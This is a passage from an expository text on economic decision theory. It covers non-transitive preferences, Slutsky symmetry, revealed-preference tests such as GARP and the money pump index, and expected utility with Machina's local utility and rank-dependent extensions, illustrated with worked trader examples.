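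Gerasimou (2010) extended Shafer's function of two holdings to incomplete preferences and proved that an agent with convex preferences of this kind always has at least one acceptable choice, and may have many. Suppose the committee of Grace and Tim has a total of 20 units of grain and timber, which the market swaps one for one. Grace, who ranks holdings by x²y, would choose (13.3, 6.7), and Tim, who ranks them by xy², would choose (6.7, 13.3). Any holding between those two is acceptable to the committee, because moving in either direction makes one of them worse off. Gerasimou shows that a further convexity condition reduces the acceptable choices to one, and that the agent's choices then satisfy the weak axiom.

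### What survives and what is lost

Much of the ordinary theory of demand survives without transitivity. Under Quah's conditions, the trader spends all its wealth, and its choice varies continuously with prices and doesn't change if all prices and its wealth double. Renou and Schlag (2014), in *Ordients*, use exchange rates to characterise best choices under constraints without a utility function, even for some rankings that no utility function can represent, such as the lexicographic ranking. Keiding and Tvede (2013), in *Revealed smooth nontransitive preferences*, prove that smooth non-transitive preferences can account for a finite set of purchases only if the prices can be rescaled so that the purchases obey the law of demand, which says that prices and quantities move in opposite directions overall.

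One loss is the *strong axiom*, which rules out cycles of any length in the preferences the trader's choices reveal. The weak axiom rules out only cycles of two. According to *Transitivity of preferences*, Rose proved in 1958 that the two axioms are equivalent for two goods, and in 1960 Gale found an example with more goods where they differ. The integrability problem has the same divide between two resources and three.

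Without transitivity, measures of welfare also lose some of their meaning. Economists estimate what a price change is worth to a consumer using *consumer surplus*. They calculate this from *compensated demand*, which is what the consumer would buy if payments offset the effect of the price change on their welfare. *Consumer Surplus when Preferences are Intransitive* (Fountain, 1981) shows that the calculation still works without transitivity, but the result no longer measures a change in utility or exactly what the consumer would be willing to pay. Fountain interprets it only as a hypothetical compensation payment. If prices change twice and the consumer receives exact compensation each time, they may not regard their final holding as equivalent to the one they started with.

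These losses matter most for groups of agents. Quah studies the weak axiom mainly because economists have plausible reasons to expect a market's total purchases to satisfy it, but much weaker reasons to expect them to satisfy the strong axiom. He reports that the data also support the restriction associated with the weak axiom more strongly than they support the additional symmetry that a utility function would require.

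## Testing for a utility function in observed purchases

Nobody can observe a trader's marginal values directly. But if the trader deals at market prices until the rates at which it would swap one resource for another match those prices, each purchase shows its rates at one holding. Economists test for a utility function by estimating how such purchases respond to prices, or by checking whether the purchases are consistent with one another.

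### The Slutsky matrix

When timber becomes more expensive, a consumer changes their purchases partly because timber costs more relative to other goods and partly because they are poorer. To separate the two effects, suppose the consumer receives just enough extra money to afford what they bought before. The *Slutsky matrix*, named after the economist Eugen Slutsky, records how purchases change after this compensation. If f(p, m) lists what the consumer buys at prices p with wealth m, the entry for goods i and j is

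sᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂pⱼ + fⱼ ∂fᵢ/∂m.

The term ∂fᵢ/∂pⱼ is the response of good i to the price of good j, and fⱼ ∂fᵢ/∂m is the response to the compensation.

For a utility maximiser, the matrix is *symmetric*, so sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ, and *negative semi-definite*, which means that for any small price changes, compensated purchases move against prices overall or don't move at all. Both properties follow from the lowest cost of reaching a given level of utility. As the price of a good rises, this cost rises at a rate equal to the amount of the good the consumer buys, so the matrix contains the second derivatives of the cost. It is symmetric because these derivatives don't depend on the order of differentiation. It is negative semi-definite because the consumer can switch to cheaper goods, so the cost never curves upwards as prices change.

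The three traders from the previous section show how the conditions differ. Each stops at (10, 10, 10) when every price is 1 and its wealth is 30.

| Marginal values | Grain's response to its own price | Grain's response to timber's price | Timber's response to grain's price | Symmetric | Negative semi-definite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (yz, xz, xy) | −6.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 | yes | yes |
| (x, y, z) | 6.67 | −3.33 | −3.33 | yes | no |
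| (y, z, x) | −3.33 | −3.33 | 6.67 | no | yes |

If the price of grain rises by 1 per cent and the trader with the field (y, z, x) receives compensation, it buys 0.067 more loads of timber. If the price of timber rises by 1 per cent instead, it buys 0.033 fewer sacks of grain. No utility function is consistent with both responses. The trader with marginal values (x, y, z) has a utility function but stops at its worst affordable holding. When the price of grain rises and this trader receives compensation, it buys more grain.

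Symmetry therefore corresponds to integrability, and negative semi-definiteness to convexity. The second correspondence assumes that the trader stops wherever its rates match the market's. A trader that always found its best affordable holding would pass both tests even if its preferences were not convex, because it would never choose a holding where convexity fails.

Symmetry also means that the order of price changes doesn't affect an exactly compensated trader's final wealth. Suppose the prices of grain and timber both double, one after the other, and the trader receives exact compensation throughout. The trader with utility xyz ends up with wealth of 47.6 in either order. The trader with the field (y, z, x) ends up with 53.0 if grain's price doubles first and 45.3 if timber's price doubles first.

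Suppose a consumer spends all their wealth, their purchases are a differentiable function of prices and wealth, and the response to wealth stays within suitable bounds. Hurwicz and Uzawa proved in 1971 that some utility function then explains the purchases if and only if the Slutsky matrix is symmetric and negative semi-definite everywhere.

Hosoya (2024), in *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory*, extends this to purchases whose response to prices has kinks. He requires only that the response be locally Lipschitz and that the two conditions hold almost everywhere. To calculate the utility of a purchase, he moves prices gradually from those the consumer paid to some fixed reference prices, adjusting the consumer's wealth along the way to compensate. The utility is the wealth the consumer has at the end. The proof is difficult because "almost everywhere" allows exceptions on any set with zero volume,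 and the path of prices is such a set, so the Slutsky matrix may be undefined at every point along it. Continuity alone would not identify the consumer's preferences. Hosoya notes that Andreu Mas-Colell found a continuous demand function that two different continuous preference relations both explain.

### A finite list of purchases

Researchers never observe a whole demand function, only a list of purchases. If a consumer buys bundle *a* when bundle *b* costs no more, the purchase reveals that *a* is at least as good as *b*. If *b* costs less, the purchase reveals that *a* is strictly better, provided the consumer always wants more. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids any cycle of these comparisons that includes a strict one.

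Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits it. Suppose the consumer bought holding aᵢ at prices pᵢ. The difficult step is to find a number uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each purchase such that, for every i and j,

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(aⱼ − aᵢ).

GARP guarantees that these numbers exist. The utility U(x) of any holding x is the smallest of the values uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − aᵢ). The inequalities make U(aᵢ) equal to uᵢ. If x costs no more than aᵢ at prices pᵢ, then pᵢ·(x − aᵢ) is zero or negative, so U(x) is at most uᵢ. Therefore, no holding the consumer could have bought for the same money has higher utility than aᵢ.

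A trader without a utility function can pass this test. Suppose the trader with the field (y, z, x) buys the three holdings from the merchant's loop, each at prices that match the trader's own rates at that holding.

| Prices | Holding bought | Cost of (11, 10, 9) | Cost of (9, 11, 10) | Cost of (10, 9, 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9, 11) | (11, 10, 9) | 299 | 299 | 302 |
| (11, 10, 9) | (9, 11, 10) | 302 | 299 | 299 |
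| (9, 11, 10) | (10, 9, 11) | 299 | 302 | 299 |

Each purchase reveals that its holding is at least as good as one of the others, and these comparisons form a cycle. None of the comparisons is strict, so a utility function still fits the purchases. In one such function, a holding's utility is its lowest cost at the three sets of prices, which is 299 for all three purchases.

Three more purchases expose the trader. Suppose it also buys (10, 11, 9), (9, 10, 11) and (11, 9, 10) at its own rates, again for 299 each. Now consider the sequence

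(11, 10, 9) → (10, 11, 9) → (9, 11, 10) → (9, 10, 11) → (10, 9, 11) → (11, 9, 10) → (11, 10, 9).

Each time the trader bought one of these holdings, the next would have cost only 298. Each is therefore revealed strictly better than the next, and the last is revealed strictly better than the first, so no increasing utility function can fit these purchases.

Passing Afriat's test shows only that the observed purchases are consistent with a utility function. A consumer passes whatever they buy if their spending grows so fast that they could not have afforded any of their new purchases earlier. A failure is harder to dismiss, because small errors in recorded prices or amounts cannot reverse a strict inequality that holds by a wide margin.

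### Can purchases reveal smoothness?

The utility function that fits the three purchases has a kink at each of them, and no smooth function can fit them. Because the comparisons form a cycle, any utility function that fits must give all three the same utility. At prices (9, 11, 10), the trader bought (10, 9, 11), but (11, 10, 9) cost the same and is equally good, so it was a best choice at those prices as well as at (10, 9, 11). A smooth utility function with positive marginal values has only one set of exchange rates between the goods at (11, 10, 9), which cannot match both sets of prices.

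*A smooth variant of the Afriat-Varian theorem* gives the exact condition for utility functions that double when every amount in the holding doubles. For any cycle of purchases, one product multiplies together what the consumer actually spent on each purchase. A second product multiplies together what the next purchase in the cycle would have cost at each purchase's prices. A function of this kind exists if the second product is never smaller than the first. For a smooth function whose price index (the cost of a unit of utility) is also smooth, the second product must always be larger. Both products are 299³ for the three purchases above, so these purchases fail the stricter condition. Pierre-André Chiappori and Jean-Charles Rochet had proved a result for more general utility functions in 1987. An infinitely differentiable utility function fits a finite list of purchases if the list has no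 revealed cycles, even cycles of ties, and the consumer never buys the same holding at different relative prices.

For a consumer who satisfies GARP, smoothness adds only the requirement that certain exact coincidences never occur. Changing one price by a tiny fraction of a penny can create or remove such a coincidence, so no realistic measurement could establish whether the consumer meets this requirement.

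Smooth *exchange rates* are even harder to refute. If a trader buys different holdings at various positive prices, there is always a smooth field that matches the prices at those holdings. The six purchases above violate GARP, but the field (y, z, x) fits them exactly. Purchases can therefore be evidence against a utility function without being evidence against smooth exchange rates.

### Tests on household spending

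Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer's *An Almost Ideal Demand System* (1980) reports one of the best-known tests. It used annual British data from 1954 to 1974 on eight groups of non-durable goods and services, including food, clothing, fuel and transport. Its equations related each group's share of spending to prices and total spending. Symmetry and *homogeneity* are both simple restrictions on the coefficients of these equations. Homogeneity means that doubling all prices and total spending leaves purchases unchanged.

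Homogeneity failed for four of the eight groups. This is more damaging than a failure of symmetry, because homogeneity doesn't depend on having a utility function. Doubling prices and wealth doesn't change a trader's stopping points, whatever its exchange-rate field. Deaton and Muellbauer found that imposing homogeneity made the errors in successive years resemble each other, and suspected that they had neglected the effects of past behaviour. If so, the data conflict with the assumption that exchange rates depend only on present holdings, and are little evidence about whether those rates are integrable.

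Statistical problems also made early rejections unreliable. Laitinen (1978) and Meisner (1979) showed that when there are many goods and few observations, standard tests reject homogeneity and symmetry much too often, even for consumers who satisfy both. Gunsilius and Sithole add in *Nonparametric Testability of Slutsky Symmetry* (2025) that a test built on a particular formula for demand cannot distinguish a failure of symmetry from a poor choice of formula.

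Haag, Hoderlein and Pendakur (2009), in *Testing and imposing Slutsky symmetry in nonparametric demand systems*, avoided such a formula. They estimated flexible curves for spending shares from Canadian household data and tested whether the slopes satisfied symmetry. Their results differed from those of traditional methods, both qualitatively and to a statistically significant degree. The result of a symmetry test can therefore depend on the chosen formula as much as on consumers' behaviour.

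The most informative comparison is between people who live alone and couples. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Browning and Chiappori (1998) used Canadian surveys of household spending to test for symmetry, and rejected it for couples but not for single people.

Browning and Chiappori also predicted how symmetry should fail if couples make efficient decisions, meaning that neither partner could gain without the other losing. A couple's Slutsky matrix would be symmetric if the partners' bargaining weights were fixed. But a price change may also shift the weights, which moves the couple's purchases towards what one partner wants. This shift adds a matrix of *rank one*, in which every column is a multiple of the same column of numbers. With four goods or fewer, any asymmetry can take this form, so testing the prediction requires at least five. Browning and Chiappori did not reject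 it for couples.

This pattern is good evidence that some rejections come from treating two people as one. It is weaker evidence that each person has a utility function, because a test can easily miss a small asymmetry. For example, the trader whose field mixes 1 per cent of (y, z, x) into (yz, xz, xy) has no utility function, but at (10, 10, 10) the effect of timber's price on its grain purchases differs from the effect of grain's price on its timber purchases by only about 0.3 per cent.

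Dette, Hoderlein and Natalie Neumeyer also concluded from Canadian data that rationality is an acceptable description of individual behaviour. But they tested negative semi-definiteness, which the trader with the field (y, z, x) satisfies at (10, 10, 10) despite having no utility function. Their result supports the kind of convexity that makes stopping points good choices, but doesn't show that a utility function exists.

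Testing symmetry is harder because surveys usually show how purchases vary across a population, not how each person would respond to a price change. The average of everyone's Slutsky matrices is not enough to test it. Gunsilius and Sithole prove that a test is possible without restricting how tastes vary, contrary to what some economists had conjectured. They consider people who buy particular amounts of two goods and work out how those amounts respond to prices, with correction terms because a price change also alters which people buy those amounts. From this they derive a condition on observable purchases that must hold if everyone's matrix is symmetric. Their proof assumes that differences in taste are unrelated to prices and income once other characteristics are taken into account. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it can be used to refute symmetry but not to confirm it.

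### How large are the departures?

A failed test shows that behaviour departs from utility maximisation, but not by how much. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a way to measure the departure in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011). For each cycle of purchases that violates GARP, they calculate how much someone could earn by buying each holding when it is relatively cheap and selling it to the consumer at the prices the consumer paid. Their *money pump index* is this profit as a share of the consumer's spending. In the cycle of six purchases above, the profit is 1 per purchase, or 6 out of 1,794, so the index is 0.33 per cent.

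When the index was applied to the supermarket purchases of several hundred American households, most households violated GARP, but the average index was only around 6 per cent. Violations were therefore common but not severe.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) measures the profit an arbitrageur could make from all of a consumer's purchases together. The arbitrageur sells the consumer each holding at the time the consumer wants it, but can buy the same holdings in any other order. The largest possible profit is the *total money pump*. Finding the best order is a problem in *optimal transport*, the mathematics of matching supplies to destinations at the lowest cost.

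In one example, a consumer buys holdings (1, 2) when prices are (1, 2), and holdings (2, 1) when prices are (2, 1), spending 5 each time. Buying the same holdings in the opposite order would have cost 4 each time, so the total money pump is 2. A trader whose marginal values at holdings (x, y) are (x, y) would stop at these purchases. This trader has a utility function, but it could have got more utility for the same money. A positive money pump can therefore result from poor choices as well as from exchange rates that fit no utility function.

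Lanier and colleagues prove that the total money pump equals the smallest amount of utility, measured in money, that the consumer could have wasted under any possible utility function. In the example, the most favourable function rates the two holdings equally, so the consumer wastes 1 each time by not buying the cheaper one. No function can make the total waste smaller than the money pump, because reordering the purchases always gives the same total utility for less money.

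The measure is an imperfect test for a utility function because it can be positive even when a utility function explains the purchases. Suppose someone buys one sack of grain at a price of 1, becomes richer, and buys two sacks at a price of 2. Any utility function that increases with grain explains both purchases. But buying two sacks at the lower price and one at the higher price would have saved 1, so the total money pump is 1. Lanier and colleagues explain that a total of zero requires more than satisfying GARP. The consumer must either weigh utility directly against money or allocate spending across all the purchases to maximise a sum of utilities.

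Their approach can also recover preferences from mistaken choices. For example, a consumer may respond to outdated prices. If the prices they have in mind vary over time in the same way as the real ones, then under some further conditions the estimated utility function approaches the true one as purchases accumulate. This assumes from the start that a true utility function exists.

*Slutsky Matrix Norms* (Aguiar and Serrano, 2017) instead measures how far the Slutsky matrix is from the nearest one that a utility maximiser could have. It splits the gap into parts for asymmetry, for responses to a proportional change in all prices and wealth, and for failures of negative semi-definiteness. For the trader with the field (y, z, x) at (10, 10, 10), the whole gap is asymmetry, which accounts for three quarters of the sum of the squared entries. For the trader with marginal values (x, y, z), the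 whole gap is a failure of negative semi-definiteness. The split is more useful here than a single index because only asymmetry shows that the exchange rates themselves fit no utility function. However, the split requires an estimate of the whole matrix, which a list of purchases doesn't provide without further assumptions.

### Seasons, storage and lasting resources

Nearly all this evidence concerns consumable goods bought by households whose needs change. Suppose a household ranks grain and timber by x³y in winter and xy³ in summer, and has 40 to spend each season. In winter, grain costs 2 and timber costs 1, so it buys (15, 10). In summer the prices are reversed, and it buys (10, 15). In each season, the other season's purchase would have cost only 35. The purchases therefore violate GARP, with a money pump index of 12.5 per cent, about twice the average for the supermarket data, even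 though each is the best choice by that season's ranking. Treating winter and summer grain as different goods would remove the violation, but, as with grain in May and grain in June, the purchases could then no longer test for a utility function.

Storage causes a similar problem. A family that stocks up on rice during a sale and buys none for two months may eat the same amount every week. Its purchases vary much more than its consumption. What it buys next also depends on how much it already has at home, which most surveys don't record.

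Household data may therefore fail the test because needs changed, stocks went unrecorded or the purchases reflect several people's preferences, even if each person was consistent at any given time. A test for an agent with lasting resources would have to rule out these explanations. The researcher could let the agent make some trades, reverse them, and check that it offers the same exchange rates as before. If it does, and its purchases still form a cycle like the six above, its preferences are inconsistent.

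## What smoothness implies about gambles

Even a complete record of a trader's purchases does not determine its attitude to risk. Two traders with the utility functions xyz and ln(xyz) rank every certain holding in the same order, so they have the same exchange rates and buy the same things in every market. But if both rank gambles by expected utility, they value an even chance of (5, 5, 5) or (15, 15, 15) differently. The first averages 125 and 3,375 to get 1,750, which is the utility of about 12.05 units of each resource. The second averages the logarithms and regards the gamble as equivalent to about 8.66 units of each. A merchant could therefore buy the gamble from the second trader for 9 units of each resource and sell it to the first for 11.

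### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A gamble is a list of possible holdings with a probability for each. The theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern concerns a ranking of all gambles that meets four conditions. It must be complete and transitive. It must be continuous, in the sense that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some chance of A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good as B. The fourth condition is *independence*, which Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, calls the cornerstone of the theory. It requires that A is at least as good as B if and only if, for any third gamble C and any positive probability p,

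a p chance of A, otherwise C, is at least as good as a p chance of B, otherwise C.

A ranking meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that gambles with higher expected utility always rank higher. The ranking determines u except for its zero and unit, so xyz and ln(xyz) describe traders with different preferences over gambles.

The idea of the proof is to measure every holding in chances of the best one:

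1. Let (15, 15, 15) be the best holding on offer and (5, 5, 5) the worst. By continuity, each holding x between them is as good as some chance of the best, with the worst otherwise. Let u(x) be that chance. For (10, 10, 10) it is 27 per cent for the trader with utility xyz and 63 per cent for the trader with utility ln(xyz).
2. By independence, replacing each holding in a gamble with its matching chance gives a gamble that is just as good.
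3. The new gamble can only end in the best holding or the worst, and its overall chance of the best is the average of u.
4. By independence again, a higher chance of the best holding is better, so the trader ranks gambles by the average of u.

If preferences over gambles are complete, transitive and continuous, some function V ranks the gambles, much as with holdings. If the preferences also satisfy independence, V can be scaled to be linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from one holding to another then changes V by the same amount whatever else the gamble contains.

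The argument for independence is that C should be irrelevant to the choice between A and B. If the trader gets C, its choice made no difference, and if it doesn't, it is better off having chosen the one it prefers. But people's choices often violate independence. Machina (2000), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, describes the best-known example, due to Maurice Allais, as follows.

| Gamble | 10% chance | 1% chance | 89% chance |
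|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C. The two pairs differ only in the last column, which is the same for both members of each pair, so independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to also prefer C to D. Defenders of the theory predicted that people would correct such choices once someone explained the mistake. Machina reports that experiments have refuted this prediction fairly convincingly.

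### Expected utility close up

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, replaced independence with smoothness. He assumed that the trader has a complete and transitive ranking of gambles, and that the function V representing it is differentiable. Near any gamble, a differentiable function is approximately linear, and linearity in the probabilities is exactly what expected utility requires. So for each gamble p there is a *local utility function* U(x; p), and if the trader moves to a nearby gamble q, the change in V is approximately

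U(x₁; p)(q₁ − p₁) + U(x₂; p)(q₂ − p₂) + … ,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two gambles' probabilities of the holding xᵢ. The error must shrink faster than the distance between the gambles. Machina's distance is small when the gambles differ by a little probability, and also when they have the same probabilities but slightly different prizes.

The simplest case beyond expected utility is a function that is quadratic in the probabilities, such as

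V = E[u] + ½(E[w])²,

where E[u] and E[w] are the averages of two functions u and w over the gamble. Suppose a change in the gamble raises E[w] by d. The second term becomes

½(E[w] + d)² = ½(E[w])² + E[w]·d + ½d².

If the change is small, ½d² is negligible. What remains is the change in E[u] plus E[w] times the change in E[w], which is the change in the average of

U(x) = u(x) + E[w]·w(x).

This is the local utility function. It depends on the gamble through E[w], so the trader gives more weight to w when E[w] is already high. The following table gives an example.

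| Holding | u | w | Local utility when (5, 5, 5) is certain | Local utility when (10, 10, 10) is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| (15, 15, 15) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Suppose this trader has (10, 10, 10) for certain, and a merchant offers a 1 per cent chance of each of the other two holdings, with a 98 per cent chance of keeping (10, 10, 10). The local utility function gives an approximate change in V of 0.01 × 0 + 0.01 × 11 − 0.02 × 6 = −0.01. The exact change is −0.00995, so the trader refuses, as an expected utility maximiser with the local utility function would.

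Over larger changes, the trader violates independence. It values (10, 10, 10) at 4 and an even chance of (5, 5, 5) or (15, 15, 15) at 3.625, so it prefers the certain holding. Now suppose it has only a 20 per cent chance of getting its choice and otherwise gets (5, 5, 5). The certain holding becomes a 20 per cent chance of (10, 10, 10), worth 0.48, and the gamble becomes a 10 per cent chance of (15, 15, 15), worth 0.545, so the trader now prefers the gamble. Its local utilities are close to 0, 2 and 5 when its prospects are poor, which makes the gamble better, and close to 0, 6 and 11 when they are good, which makes the certain holding better.

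Machina assumed that the function V is smooth. *Smooth preferences and the approximate expected utility hypothesis* (Allen, 1987) puts the conditions on the ranking of gambles itself, as Debreu had done for holdings. Mild smoothness conditions on a continuous and complete ranking imply several local versions of expected utility, in which some utility function representing the ranking is linear in the probabilities for small changes.

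In these theorems, "approximate expected utility" describes only choices among gambles that are close to one another. The trader in the table approximately maximises expected utility near every gamble, but it uses a different utility function near each one, and no single function predicts both of its choices above. Similarly, a curved surface is nearly flat around every point but not overall.

### Small gambles and exchange rates

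Smoothness does connect gambles to the exchange-rate field. Suppose the trader has a certain holding x, and its local utility function there is differentiable. That function's marginal values at x are the same as those of the trader's ranking of certain holdings, apart from a common multiple. If the trader is offered a gamble between small trades v and v′, with probabilities p and 1 − p, it therefore accepts if

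p g(x)·v + (1 − p) g(x)·v′ > 0,

provided the trades are small enough. It values each possible trade at its usual rates and takes the average.

For example, the traders with utilities xyz and ln(xyz) both value the three resources equally at (10, 10, 10). Both would accept a coin toss in which they gain 0.12 tonnes of ore or lose 0.1 sacks of grain. If they would instead gain 6 tonnes or lose 5 sacks, the first trader accepts and the second refuses. The exchange rates determine the answer to the small toss but not to the large one, because attitudes to large risks also depend on how marginal values change as holdings change. Those changes can differ between utility functions that represent the same ranking.

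This connection requires the ranking of *gambles* to be smooth. Smooth exchange rates between riskless holdings do not guarantee this, since a trader can have them without having any consistent ranking of gambles.

### What carries over from expected utility

Many results about expected utility still hold because one can check a large change between gambles by adding up small steps along a path, using the local utility function at each point to value the next step. In the example above, value changes at a rate of −0.5 at the start of the move from the certain (10, 10, 10) to the even chance of the other two holdings, and at a rate of −0.25 at the end. The average rate is −0.375, which is exactly 3.625 − 4.

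Machina uses this method to extend three standard results to smooth rankings of gambles over wealth:

- The trader always prefers to shift probability from smaller amounts to larger ones if and only if all its local utility functions are increasing.
- It dislikes every *mean-preserving spread*, which is a change that makes the outcome more variable without changing its average, if and only if all its local utility functions are concave.
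- One trader is everywhere more averse to risk than another if and only if its local utility function at every gamble is more concave than the other's.

The trader in the table isn't averse to every spread, because its local utilities near (5, 5, 5) rise faster at the top. *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion* proves that the result about spreads also holds for gambles over several goods. In *A correspondence theorem between expected utility and smooth utility*, Chew, Epstein and Zilcha give a general theorem for translating propositions about expected utility into propositions about smooth rankings of such gambles.

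The method of adding up steps assumes that V exists. An agent might instead have only a disposition to accept or refuse small shifts of probability. Its local utility functions would then be like an exchange-rate field, with probabilities in place of resources, and there might be no V consistent with all of them. Probabilities add up to 1, so a gamble among three holdings has only two free probabilities, and a gamble among four has three. With four or more holdings, V exists only if the local utility functions satisfy a version of the Frobenius condition, for the same reason that exchange rates among three resources must.

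Without independence, we can't assume that an agent choosing between two gambles will ignore the outcomes they share. When there is more than one resource, we also can't assume that it will compare resources the same way in a gamble as it does under certainty. An expected utility maximiser that always considers a load of timber worth two sacks of grain makes the same judgment about what it would have in each possible outcome of a gamble. Karni (1988), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis of Multivariate Risk Aversion*, points out that this can fail for smooth rankings in general. Each local utility function ranks bundles of goods, but that ranking can vary from gamble to gamble and can differ from how the agent ranks bundles received for certain.

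Suppose a trader has x sacks of grain and y loads of timber, and ranks gambles by

V = E[x] + ½(E[2√y])².

For certain holdings this equals x + 2y, so a load of timber is always worth two sacks. The local utility function is x + E[2√y]·2√y. If the trader faces an even chance of having 4 loads or 16, it would give up 3 sacks in the bad outcome for another load there, but only 1.5 sacks in the good outcome. The trader's exchange rates for certain holdings are constant, but a merchant can't tell from them which contingent trades it will accept.

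Karni shows that one trader is at least as risk averse as another only if, at every gamble, its local utility function is an increasing, concave transformation of the other's, so both must rank bundles the same way there. He also considers someone deciding how much to save at an uncertain rate of interest. Under expected utility, one can sometimes work out whether greater risk aversion leads to more saving from how the person would save at known rates. With a general smooth ranking, knowing how they would save at known rates is not enough.

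### Traders that dislike even tiny risks

Some well-known alternatives to expected utility are not smooth in Machina's sense. A *rank-dependent* trader orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and weights each one by its place in the order as well as its probability. If F is the chance of an outcome no better than a given one, the trader replaces F with g(F), where g rises from 0 to 1. Let

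g(F) = 1.4F − 0.4F².

On a fair coin toss, the worse outcome gets a weight of g(½) = 0.6 and the better one gets 0.4.

Suppose this trader measures holdings by their balanced equivalents, so it ranks holdings it is sure to get by the product xyz. It starts with (10, 10, 10) and will win or lose a small amount e of every resource on a coin toss. It gives the loss a weight of 0.6 and the win a weight of 0.4, so it values the toss at 0.6(10 − e) + 0.4(10 + e) = 10 − 0.2e. The table compares how much of each resource it would give up to avoid the toss with how much the trader with utility ln(xyz) would give up.

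| Stake, in units of each resource | Rank-dependent trader pays | Trader with utility ln(xyz) pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.000005 |

The amount the rank-dependent trader would give up to avoid the gamble falls in proportion to the stake. For the other trader, it falls in proportion to the square of the stake, so it soon becomes negligible as the stake shrinks. Segal and Spivak (1990) name these patterns in *First order versus second order risk aversion*. The difference matters when the odds are favourable. Unlike the two expected utility maximisers, the rank-dependent trader refuses the toss between 0.12 tonnes of ore and 0.1 sacks of grain, and would refuse the same terms at any smaller stake. It has an ordinary exchange rate between ore and grain but won't apply it to risky trades.

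Its ranking has a kink at riskless holdings because even a small spread divides the outcome into a worse half and a better half, which get different weights. When e changes sign, the halves swap places and so do the weights. Machina proves that whenever g is smooth but not a straight line, a rank-dependent ranking has kinks of this kind at *every* gamble, although it can respond smoothly when only the probabilities change. An expected utility maximiser may have kinks at particular amounts, such as where a higher rate of income tax begins, but expected utility never requires them everywhere.

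Much of the theory still applies to rank-dependent rankings. In *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities*, Chew, Karni and Safra (1987) use a weaker notion of differentiability that these rankings can satisfy. They show that one trader with such a ranking is more risk averse than another if and only if both its utility function and its weighting function g are concave transformations of the other's. Their results on diversification and on the demand for a safe asset agree only partly with the standard ones. Machina's rule of thumb is that results about smooth rankings extend to rank-dependent ones unless they involve the effects of small changes in the prizes.

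### Plans made before the gamble resolves

Lasting resources raise a difficulty for independence that is separate from the agent's attitude to risk. Someone who wins a meal and eats it at once has no further decision to make, but a trader that wins a tonne of ore will use it later. The ore's value may then depend on preparations the trader had to make before knowing whether it would win.

Suppose a trader will receive a shipment of either timber (s = 0) or ore (s = 1), and must equip its workshop beforehand. It chooses a number a from 0 to 1, where 0 suits timber perfectly and 1 suits ore perfectly. Its payoff is

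1 − (a − s)².

If the chance of ore is p, the expected payoff of plan a is

1 − (1 − p)a² − p(1 − a)².

This is highest at a = p, so the trader hedges in proportion to the odds. Substituting a = p gives the value of the gamble:

V(p) = 1 − p(1 − p).

A shipment certain to be timber and a shipment certain to be ore are each worth 1 to the trader, but a shipment with an even chance of being either is worth only 0.75. Independence requires a mixture of two equally good prospects to be as good as either one, so the trader's ranking of shipments violates it. Yet the trader chose its plan by maximising expected payoff and has no further preference for or against risk. The usual argument for independence fails because one plan has to serve both the timber and ore outcomes, so they are no longer separate.

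Economists call such rankings *induced preferences*, the subject of Machina's *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (1984). This ranking fits the earlier quadratic form exactly, with u = 1 − s and w = √2·s. Its local utility function, 1 − s + 2ps, equals the payoff from the plan a = p apart from a constant. If the chance of ore changes slightly, keeping the old plan is almost as good as choosing a new one, so the trader values the change as though its plan were fixed. With a fixed plan, the trader is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. The local utility function here therefore corresponds to a real feature of the agent, the plan it has made.

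V(p) is smooth because the trader can adjust the plan gradually. If the trader had to equip the workshop entirely for timber or entirely for ore, V(p) would be the larger of p and 1 − p. This has a kink at one half, where the trader switches plans.

The same effect arises in a market, because resources that last can be traded after a gamble resolves. Suppose the trader with utility xyz will receive either (20, 5, 5) or (5, 20, 5), with equal chances, and all three resources trade at equal prices. If the trader learns the result while the market is still open, it can reach (10, 10, 10) either way, so the gamble is as good as 10 units of each resource. If the market closes first, the trader must make the same trades whatever the result. Its best option is to sell 0.89 units each of grain and timber for 1.77 units of ore, which leaves it with about (19.1, 4.1, 6.8) or (4.1, 19.1, 6.8). The gamble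 is then as good as only 8.1 units of each. A utility function over the holdings the trader receives can't capture this difference, since the possible holdings and their probabilities are the same in both cases.

Early news is therefore valuable to such a trader. In the workshop example it is worth p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the odds are even. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish this planning value from a psychological preference for learning early or late how much one will consume, which some economic models assume. The workshop trader has no such preference, so it would pay for news before it equips the workshop but not afterwards.

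This suggests how to interpret an apparent violation of independence. If the violation disappears when the gamble resolves before the agent has to plan, the agent may be an expected utility maximiser whose plans were missing from the description. Treating "timber with the workshop equipped for ore" as a different outcome from "timber with the workshop equipped for timber" would then restore independence. If the violation remains, as it would for a trader whose tastes really follow the quadratic formula, a fuller account of the agent's plans won't restore independence. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, take a different approach to non-linear induced preferences, a problem they trace to work by David Kreps and Evan Porteus in 1979. Their theory allows the agent's tastes to change over time, while the range of tastes it might come to have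 narrows or stays the same.

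## Whether a utility function over resources amounts to a goal

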